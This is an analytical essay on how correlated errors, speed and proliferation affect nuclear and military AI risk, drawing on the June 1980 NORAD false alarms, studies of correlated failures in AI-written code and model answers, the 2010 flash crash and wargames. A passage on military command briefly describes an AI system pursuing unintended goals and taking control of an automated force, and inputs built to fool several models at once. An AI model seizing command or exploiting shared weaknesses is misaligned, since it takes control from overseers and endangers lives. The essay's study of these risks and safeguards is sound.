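The officers at the four command posts worked in different buildings, but they had learned the same doctrine, followed checklists based on it and looked at data from NORAD. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that they gave a screen of random numbers too much weight even though they could see that the sensors had found nothing. Their procedures, which included no checklist for a display that nobody trusted, assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. The same assumption shaped the officers' judgment, which was supposed to correct the procedures.

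Until June 1980, the rules made little use of the independent data. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack, even though his other display showed direct sensor data. One of the fixes made afterwards required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with that data before alerting the crews.

Events also affect how closely people's errors are connected. Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously to the same alarms if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. In a crisis, everyone in the chain becomes readier to believe in an attack at the same time. In the model, β rises when a false alarm would be most dangerous, so good results in quiet years may make the system look safer than it is.

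Sagan also argued that adding backups can cause accidents. Extra parts make a system more complicated and create failures that nobody foresaw. For example, NORAD sent the line-check message to make communications more dependable, but in the June alarms that message carried the false warning of attack. People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking too, which may be how six nuclear missiles got past three groups of airmen in 2007. Leaders who trust their backups may also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

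Satellites and radars do back each other up, and they ended the alarms, so Sagan's argument doesn't show that redundancy makes things worse overall. But it does mean that anyone adding a check should ask what new information the check brings and what new ways of failing it introduces.

### Programs that fail together

Software makes it easy to copy a check, but a copy has all the faults of the original. Engineers hoped to solve this by having separate teams each write a program for the same task and letting the majority decide. That works as intended only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

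In Knight and Leveson's experiment, twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming object. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more, comparing its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

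The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The students found the same parts of the problem hard and made similar mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Drawing students from two universities did not help, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both.

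Some supporters of majority voting had suggested that it would allow each program to be less reliable, and even that hobbyists could supply the software by mail order. Sagan worried about this kind of overconfidence in backups. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested one small problem, and that several programs might still be better than one.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had the same geometrical error, which appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in different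 languages.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues recommend it. However, one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs easily outvote it. Voting removed unusual errors but not the most common one, so the worst groups of three, whose members shared that fault, still failed on 419 inputs.

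Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement in reliability that they would have achieved if they had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. If each program fails once in 100 times, three independent programs would cut failures by about 97%, and 43% of that improvement would be a cut of about 42%.

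Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared origins, which suggests that models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

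*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent test on legal questions, found that when models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. Shared errors probably don't fully explain why the vote did worse than the best model, because the vote also included weaker models.

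People also fall for tempting wrong answers, so a human comparison is useful. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasting errors across 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 among models from three companies, where 1 means the errors rise and fall in perfect step. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

None of these figures measures β for missile warning. An agreement rate counts only the cases in which both models failed, whereas β depends on how often one check fails when another does. Answering law exam questions is also very different from recognizing a missile's infrared plume. But enough of these studies show correlated errors that three models from three companies should not count as three independent checks.

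*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains why checks built by different companies may not be independent. Companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and use the same tests to decide whether a model is good enough. An input designed to fool one model can also fool others, so an enemy could defeat several checks with the same input.

Inside a single force, the same model might write the intelligence summary, rank the targets and recommend what to do. A commander would then see three products that agree, as the screens did in November 1979. A faulty update could also affect many units on the same day. The Pentagon's plan to field new commercial models within 30 days of release adds to this risk, because a model would be in wide use before anyone had much experience with it. NORAD had more variety in 1980, when it responded to the second June alarm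 by switching to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

Rival states can have the same weakness even if they have different suppliers, because their models may have been trained on much of the same data. If so, both sides could misread the same event as hostile at the same time. This is speculative, but the concern that one side's alarm might set off the other's is older than AI. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American false alert and start a chain reaction. One official could only answer, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". The other side's scepticism is a useful check on a false alarm, but it is a weaker check if both sides' software tends to make the same mistakes.

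### AI as a different kind of check

AI could still make warning safer. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that automation, used properly, can make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. Automation has already made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. The events of June 1980 support their argument, since one of NORAD's repairs was a program that checked each outgoing warning against the incoming data. Fatigue and expectations about Soviet intentions do not affect such a program. It would probably have caught the bad chip before any bomber crew left its barracks.

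A trained model might do something similar with the sensor data itself. It would not have to be very good, as long as its failures were independent of the other checks' failures.

Whether the checks are independent depends largely on where the AI model is used in the warning process. A model adds a separate check if it works directly from satellite and radar data and reports only after the warning teams have reached their own conclusion. If the model instead combines the data into the picture that all the teams look at, they all receive the same errors. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output, would then make their judgments even less independent.

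Horowitz and colleagues recognise this danger. They also wrote mostly about older systems that follow fixed rules, and in 2019 they considered machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved greatly since then, but their examples of safer airliners and power plants, like NORAD's message-tracing program, are still better evidence about rule-based automation than about trained models. The best-supported use of automation as an extra check is therefore fairly modest, with simple software comparing two sources and flagging any differences.

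A system with independent checks also needs a rule for what happens when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Nuclear warning has no response that is safe in every case, because a state that always waits when its checks disagree may wait through a real attack. Waiting is less dangerous for a state with submarines safely at sea, so it can let more checks interrupt the process.

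### Keeping one failure from spreading

The same reasoning applies to orders travelling down a chain of command. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes how automation removes people who could stop a bad order. In a human army, subordinates mostly obey, but they can question an order, delay it or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. A pilot who directs several drones has no human wingmen to do this. If a lead drone later takes over dividing up the mission, the nearest person is one level further up the chain.

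If one person commanded a fully automated force, whoever took control of that position would control the whole force. Torges has in mind a foreign hacker, an insider staging a coup, or an AI system that pursues goals its owners did not intend. The danger grows well before that point, because a handful of people or machines is easier to compromise than a thousand.

Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard borrowed from nuclear command. Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires authentication codes and communications that are hard to hack. Containment limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, and avoids any weakness shared by the whole force. Soundness of command adds a check on the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to agree to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.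 Torges expects commanders to accept integrity and containment because these protect their control, and to resist soundness because it limits that control.

Nuclear forces offer little precedent for checking whether an order is sound, at least in America, where nobody can veto the president's order to use nuclear weapons. Torges writes that no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries, but this seems truer of conventional forces than of nuclear ones.

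Machines that refuse unlawful orders would also be vulnerable to common-cause failure. If a thousand drones use the same model to judge whether an order is legal, they provide only one independent check, because a lie that deceives one will deceive the rest. A thousand soldiers also share the same training, but they are unlikely to all believe the same lie. Containment therefore looks like the most valuable of the three for an automated force, because it reduces the number of shared weaknesses and limits the damage from those that remain.

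Finding shared weaknesses takes deliberate effort. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new fail-safe reviews, taking account of AI, in every nuclear-armed state. These are periodic, independent examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that people make the important judgments, and that tests can show whether a technology works, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that these assumptions may no longer hold. It also says that most people who build advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

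A useful review would list what each pair of checks has in common, including data, base models, suppliers and update dates. The reviewers could then feed a realistic false attack into the system at a separate test facility and see which checks caught it. Such a review before 1979 would probably have exposed NORAD's dependence on a single stream of processed data.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* showed that testing cannot establish that checks are independent at the very high levels of reliability that life-critical systems need. To be 95% confident that a set of checks jointly misses fewer than one false attack in a million, reviewers would need about three million realistic trials without a joint miss. They would have to start again whenever an update changed the software, which for commercial models may mean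 every few months.

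## Decision time in nuclear crises and at machine speed

An independent check is useful only if its result arrives before someone has to decide. Nuclear command has always involved both slow and fast decisions, so it is inaccurate to contrast slow nuclear decisions with fast AI-enabled ones. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first, frantic days and later dropped them. A warning of incoming missiles, by contrast, leaves only minutes to decide.

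Conventional war with AI also has a fast part and a slow part. In the first four weeks of the war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, about one every four minutes. One military analysis called the cycle of finding, striking and rechecking a target a "90-second war", but the war went on for months. In both nuclear crises and conventional war with AI, the danger depends on how much can happen in the fast part before a person with new information can stop it.

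### The minutes after a warning

Missile flight times shaped the American launch procedure, which dates from the early 1960s, Bruce Blair explained in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. Blair was a former launch officer who became one of the procedure's most persistent critics. The first early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, so half of a land-based missile's flight was over before anyone knew about it. Satellites that detect the launch itself later added most of the missing warning time.

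To fire the silo missiles before warheads destroy them, the president has to leave about three minutes for sending the order and launching. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that he would have at most twelve minutes to decide. Together these figures give a rough timetable:

| Step | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine near the US coast |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | almost at once | almost at once |
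| Warning teams assess it and officers hold a conference | until about minute 15 | has to be much quicker |
| President decides | about minutes 15 to 27 | by about minute 12 |
| Command center sends the order and silo crews fire | minutes 27 to 30 | minutes 12 to 15 |
| First warheads land | about minute 30 | about minute 15 |

The fifteen minutes for assessment and conference are the time left after the other steps. If assessment and conference took as long for a submarine-launched missile, the missile would land just as the president began to decide.

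Submarines at sea can launch after the first warhead has landed, so the deadline does not apply to them. The deadline comes partly from the policy of keeping launch on warning available, which American officials and advisers have argued about for decades. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the science adviser Richard Garwin thought the policy could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post*.

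Waiting during the half hour helps show whether an alarm is real. If satellites report an attack and the radars find nothing ten minutes later where the missiles should be, the alarm is probably false. A president who waits until the missiles are due has even clearer evidence. In the false alarm of June 3, 1980, the first submarine-launched missiles on the display should have landed about nine minutes before the Pentagon duty officer called his higher-level conference. The absence of explosions by then was good evidence that there had been no attack.

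AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic glide weapons will cut decision time to single-digit minutes. These weapons are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they can steer around sensors, so defenders detect them later. The warning seems too strong for a glider launched on a large rocket, since satellites should still detect the rocket's plume. The greater loss would be time for radar to confirm the attack. A president might learn of the attack as early as with an ordinary missile but have to decide on satellite evidence alone.

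### Three hundred replies in ten minutes

Suppose two rival forces each have software that answers the other's moves, for instance in jamming or cyber operations, and each reply takes two seconds. The two systems would exchange 300 replies during a ten-minute conference. Two governments sending one reply a day between them would take about ten months to exchange as many.

The programs' settings determine whether such an exchange escalates, and their speed determines how long people have to notice. If each reply is 1% stronger than the last, the exchange is about twenty times as strong after 300 replies (1.01^300). If each is 1% weaker, it falls to about 5% of its original strength (0.99^300). After the first minute, the escalating exchange would be only about 35% stronger than at the start, which might not alarm anybody.

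Testing the two sides' programs together could show in advance which direction their interaction would take, but neither side has the other's program. AI Frontiers therefore expects the first direct encounter between military AI systems to happen in a real confrontation. Two-second replies are realistic for electronic signals and decisions to fire, but the fighting that follows will usually be slower, because drones and missiles have to fly to their targets and stocks run out.

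### The crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems driving each other in this way comes from the stock market. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two American regulators and also analyzes the trading records.

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, were among the first buyers. SIFMA's *Spotlight* (2020), a review by the securities industry's trade association, describes how buyers then started selling to reduce their holdings. Each resale added to the trading volume,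 which would make a program that followed volume sell faster.

By 2:45:28 the outstanding offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it was almost back to where it had been. The Dow Jones share index had fallen by about 9%, according to IT Brew (2025), although roughly a quarter of that fall came before the big sale began. According to SIFMA, the market had lost around $1 trillion in value at its lowest point.

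This could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Their programs had coped well with ordinary days, but these traders and the other intermediaries, who buy from sellers and sell on to buyers, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

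The five-second pause ended the fall in the futures contract, but individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some of them, and orders went to other exchanges that had not. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, according to the CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange. That was more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover.

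Regulators responded with pauses that apply across exchanges. If a share's price stays outside a set band for fifteen seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls 7%, the whole market stops for fifteen minutes, except late in the day. The whole market stopped four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and trading resumed each time. SIFMA counts this as a success for the rules. However, the pandemic slump had an obvious outside cause, so it is evidence that halts can work smoothly when investors are frightened, but weaker evidence that they would stop another crash that starts with software.

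### From a flash crash to a flash war

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, compared rival armed forces to rival trading firms. Both keep their programs secret, so nobody can know in advance how two rival programs will behave together. If military programs triggered each other, they could turn a skirmish into a war before either government understood what was happening. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* includes this "flash war" among the common predictions about military AI.

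Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, imagines a war over Taiwan in which neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel and sinks it. At 7:20 an American advisory system recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House authorises a bomber flight. The Chinese system classifies the activity that follows as preparation for an attack and recommends a limited strike on American bases, which Chinese leaders approve at 7:50. At 7:55 the American system recommends a nuclear strike.

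In Johnson's story, unlike in the stock market crash, people approve the decisive steps. They take about five minutes over each, so they have several chances to stop, but they go ahead because the advice arrives quickly and they trust it. In the crash, nobody had to approve anything between 2:32 and 2:45. A military version of the crash would need weapons on both sides that are allowed to fire without further approval, while Johnson's scenario needs only hurried leaders with persuasive software. The scenario is fiction, so it shows that such a war is conceivable but not how likely it is.

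The comparison with markets is weakest when it comes to how escalation ends. All trading in the futures contract took place on one exchange, which could stop everybody at once. Rivals at war have no common authority that can do this. Their situation is more like that of the individual shares, which kept trading on other exchanges when one exchange slowed down.

Markets also tend to correct themselves more than military crises do. A share in a healthy company that costs one cent is a bargain, so buyers have good reason to return once they have had time to look. A government that has just lost a ship has less reason to assume that the loss was a mistake. Fear of nuclear war could make leaders hold back, but only once they know what is happening. Exchanges can also undo damage, as Nasdaq did when it announced that it would cancel all trades more than 60% off the market price. SIFMA lists illegal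 manipulation among the causes of the 2010 crash, but a wartime enemy would consider deceiving the other side's software a normal part of fighting.

Armed forces do have one advantage over markets, because an exchange of replies between two sides stops when either side stops replying. A state could therefore pause an exchange on its own by installing an automated lock, a mechanism that can only prevent or delay the use of a weapon. If the lock stopped the software after ten replies until a person approved more, the exchange in the earlier example would pause after twenty seconds, when it was only about 10% stronger than at the start. But a force that pauses during a real attack may lose, so commanders might set the limit very high or switch it off in a crisis.

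### What wargames have tested

There has never been a war between two nuclear powers with AI-enabled forces. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* concedes that the debate is largely speculative apart from what researchers have learned from wargames.

RAND, an American research institute, published an early example in 2020. Yuna Wong, who led the study, described the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

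In the game, the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended, and Wong recalled that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody much cared, but the fighting killed people, and after the first deaths the players treated it as a different conflict. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. Giving machines more freedom means accepting some loss of control, much like making what Schelling called a threat that "leaves something to chance". RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

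The game explored a conventional conflict with machines that did not yet exist, so someone had to imagine how they would behave. A single game also cannot show how the same crisis would have gone at human speed. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. The game is good evidence that knowledgeable people could lose control of such a crisis, but we can infer little from it about how often they would.

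Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes a later exercise, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, that looked for ways to prevent accidents. It was set six years ahead, in a South China Sea crisis in which the United States and China both used large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. Current rules for avoiding collisions suit such vehicles poorly, since some of the rules require a lookout on board. The experts concluded that America and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to. Tom Shugart, who convened the exercise, argued that the United States would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway, and that a careful driver has fewer accidents even on a road with reckless ones. This is a reasonable answer to the lack of an enforcer when the danger is a collision. It is less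 reassuring once shooting has started, because the side that follows the rules may then be at a disadvantage.

### How fast conventional war could change nuclear plans

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that machine speed could also raise the risk of nuclear war even if no software enters nuclear command. Leaders who fear a quick conventional defeat may rely more on launch on warning. They could also turn to predelegation, giving subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, in case a war kills the leaders or leaves them no time for a considered decision.

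Either change would affect later crises, including slow ones. Launch on warning makes a false alarm more dangerous, and predelegation increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch would not prevent either change, since a local commander with predelegated authority is human. Edward Geist of RAND made a similar argument in *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (World Economic Forum, 2018), warning that leaders who fear losing if they hesitate will be more willing to fire.

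Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this chain of events. Leaders generally want to keep control of nuclear decisions and avoid limiting their own options. Nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war going badly, and a quick conventional defeat would not necessarily destroy a state's ability to retaliate. This last point is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a conventional attack could then damage nuclear command. A state that trusts its second-strike force would also be under less pressure.

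The war with Iran was fast and made heavy use of AI, but it cannot settle the question because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond to the pressure. A war between two nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and China, would be a real test.

### Whether AI gives leaders more time

AI could also lengthen the time for a nuclear decision. Horowitz argues that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for the person who has to respond, and that people with more time are more likely to reason carefully than rely on intuition. Johnson agrees that better information could give commanders longer to decide.

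A simple subtraction shows what this could achieve:

time to decide = flight time − detection and assessment − sending the order and firing

In the timetable above, assessment and conference take fifteen minutes, which leaves the president twelve to decide. If software shortened those fifteen minutes to ten, he would have seventeen, a substantial gain, and no machine would need to take part in the launch decision.

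However, software cannot make the radars detect a missile sooner, so in a land-based attack the president can have evidence from both satellites and radars for at most about seventeen minutes, from minute 10 to minute 27. If software alerted him at minute two, he would have eight more minutes, but with only satellite evidence. The extra time would help him prepare, but it could also let him make up his mind before radar data, the best check on a false alarm, was available.

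Some of the delay in past alarms came from procedures rather than data processing. The alert of June 3, 1980 continued long after NORAD had rejected the warning, and better software would not have shortened that period without changes to the procedures.

Faster assessment with AI gives the president more time to decide only if nobody else uses up the minutes saved. A rival could cancel the gain with faster or better-hidden weapons. If AI saves five minutes of assessment but a new missile arrives ten minutes sooner, the president has five minutes less than before. The state's own military could also take up the time by planning more complicated options, or by using early signs of a launch to strike first. Johnson lists this last use among the things AI could do for commanders. It would leave the enemy with less time and a reason to shorten its own procedures.

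In *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) borrows an analogy from Robert Jervis to explain why safety improvements may disappear in this way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. The analogy fits a deliberate contest between governments better than a false alarm outside a crisis, when neither side is trying to frighten the other and so would not offset a safety improvement by taking more risks.

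A state that wanted its president to keep the saved time could require this in its procedures, for example by forbidding officers to present strike options until radar data had arrived. This rule would still leave the president up to seventeen minutes in a land-based attack, but it could use up nearly all the available time if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

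## From a few nuclear states to many users of military AI

A state that slows its own procedures is still exposed to the haste of its rivals, so the number of rivals matters. A group of *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of possible opponents. The nine states with nuclear weapons today form 36 pairs. Sixty states, about as many as have endorsed the main American-led declaration on military AI, form 1,770, which is about 49 times as many pairs from less than seven times as many states.

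Most of those pairs have nothing to fight about. By a rough count, seven of the 36 nuclear pairs are seriously hostile: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, Russia with Britain and France, and India with Pakistan and China. If sixty users of military AI had the same number of hostile pairs per state, there would be about 47. The number of hostile pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, because states mostly quarrel with their neighbours and with great powers.

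The Cold War also had more than two nuclear states. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969. Nuclear peace therefore did not depend on there being only two such states. But the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the warheads, and the United States and Russia still own most of them. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600.

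### What a count of pairs leaves out

A contest between three states is harder to stabilise than three separate contests between two. If the United States builds enough weapons to deter Russia and China at once, each of them faces more American weapons than it would take to deter it alone, and has a reason to build more. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and AP notes that China has less motivation to accept limits because its arsenal is so much smaller. In a crisis, a strike on one state can also alarm another. American land-based missiles fired at North Korea would fly over Russia, where warning officers would have minutes to judge whether Russia was the target.

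Counting states also leaves out armed groups. The Houthis in Yemen have fired Iranian-designed drones and missiles at ships and at Israel, and the governments under attack have had to decide how far to hold Iran responsible.

Analyzing states in pairs is only useful if the victim of an attack knows who attacked. The victim usually knows who launched a land-based ballistic missile, because satellites detect the launch. But a small drone can be launched from almost anywhere. In June 2025, Ukraine hid attack drones in trucks, had them driven close to Russian air bases, and damaged bombers from Russia's nuclear force. Ukraine immediately claimed responsibility. If the attacker had kept quiet, the victim might have had several suspects, and a third state that wanted a war between two others could exploit that uncertainty.

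Automation adds a second uncertainty, about whether an action was planned. In *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, Kahn (2022) points out that this could be difficult to tell, especially if the state using the automated system understands it poorly. A government might correctly identify its attacker and still not know whether anyone had decided to attack.

### Plutonium, chips and files

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take an enrichment plant or a reactor to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out, and its inspectors can weigh the material. If a state tests a bomb underground, seismometers on other continents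 detect it. Monitoring is imperfect. Israel built its arsenal without an acknowledged test, and in 2010 North Korea surprised many outsiders by showing visiting Americans a working enrichment plant. But because a bomb requires scarce materials, states that wanted to limit its spread had something they could control.

Military AI has no ingredient comparable to the fissile material in nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite three other differences between nuclear weapons and AI from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of the bomb. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons need large physical plants. AI may also change considerably during a single negotiation, though nuclear weapons changed over decades. Copying a trained model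 costs almost nothing, and commercial drones are cheap enough for small armies to buy in large numbers.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, since training the most capable models takes a great many of them. The United States restricts their sale to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes new limits that also cover computing power rented by Chinese entities in data centres abroad. The comparison with fissile material is weaker here because a developer can train a model on chips in another country, while a bomb-maker must physically possess the plutonium. Chip controls may slow a rival's development of the most capable models, but they do much less to limit simpler systems, such as a drone that only has to recognise a truck.

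It is also hard to see what a rival has. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and according to Fujimoto and Benz the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI, and researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence about what a model will do that all experts would accept. A drone that waits for a human command and one that attacks by itself may differ only in their settings, which a software update could change the day after an inspection.

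### Waltz, Sagan and weapons that cannot destroy a country

Kenneth Waltz believed that the spread of nuclear weapons would make states more careful. If he was right, the spread of military AI might seem less worrying. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) recounts his argument that leaders facing a nuclear power need only "easy calculations of what one country can do to another" to see that they should avoid war. A few weapons that might survive an attack would be enough for a new nuclear state to have this effect. Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations that handle the weapons have their own habits and interests. In some new nuclear states, civilians might have little control over the army, officers might want to strike a rival before it catches up, and safety devices might be poor. More nuclear states would then mean more accidents and more reckless plans.

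Waltz and Sagan could both find support for their views in the fighting at Kargil in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and hundreds of soldiers died. Waltz's side can point out that the war stayed small, while Sagan's can point to the weak civilian oversight of the Pakistani generals who planned the operation and to the failure of nuclear weapons to deter them.

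Waltz's argument depends on damage so large that nobody can misjudge it. Software that finds targets faster instead shifts the odds in a battle by an amount that neither side knows beforehand, so both can expect to win. A capability is also less likely to frighten rivals who cannot observe it. Nuclear states may still be cautious when they fight with AI-enabled forces, but that caution comes from their nuclear weapons, and states without them do not become more cautious by owning more drones.

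Zatsepina argues that, under current conditions, more AI does not bring more stability. She accepts that AI might detect threats more reliably or help leaders understand a rival, but thinks these benefits require transparency and trust that the major powers lack. States also mean different things by deterrence. In her account, Russian doctrine relies more than Western doctrine on coercion and early escalation, so software built around one side's assumptions may misread the other's signals. More users would presumably mean more such mismatches. Her argument identifies a plausible danger but doesn't measure it, because it is conceptual and contains no evidence about what Russia has installed.

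Sagan's argument applies to military AI better than Waltz's does, because it depends only on organisations being fallible, as all armies are. If each of sixty forces had one dangerous malfunction in twenty years, there would be an average of three a year worldwide. Most would kill far fewer people than a nuclear accident could, and would not escalate. The risk of nuclear war depends on how many of them involve a nuclear state, as the mistaken plan to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war did.

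### The hotline and the rules at sea

Rivals have made accidents less dangerous without trusting each other. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his coded telegrams by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed text instead of speech, which gave translators exact words and leaders a little time to think. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to investigate.

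A further agreement in 1971 spelled out when each side had to contact the other. For example, they had to do so if an unexplained incident might set off a nuclear weapon, or if a missile-warning system detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more everyday danger. American and Soviet warships had been following each other for years, and sometimes collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other's ships, not to shine searchlights at a ship's bridge, and to signal their intentions. The agreement did not limit weapons or involve inspectors. Officers from both navies met regularly to go through complaints. The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, although incidents did not stop entirely, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped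 two American ones in the Black Sea.

It worked partly because a captain could see when the other side broke the rules. This favours AI agreements on what machines do near each other over agreements on how those actions are chosen. Anyone nearby can see an uncrewed boat cut across a ship's path, but not whether a person approved the turn.

Hotlines and rules for military encounters become harder to arrange as more states use military AI, but not impossible. Linking every pair of sixty states would take 1,770 separate hotlines, while one shared system would need sixty connections. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including the American and Chinese ones, approved a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, so such rules can extend beyond two rivals.

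### What states have promised about AI

Governments have made several commitments on military AI since 2023, and none of the five below is legally binding.

| Commitment | Who made it | What governments published | Who confirmed it | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Full text | Each endorsing state | Published national policies, but hardly their use |
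| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | A sentence in each side's account of the meeting | Both | Nothing inside either command system |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | General Assembly, as a recommendation | Full text and votes | States voting in favour | The votes |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Short, nearly matching statements | Both | Very little so far |
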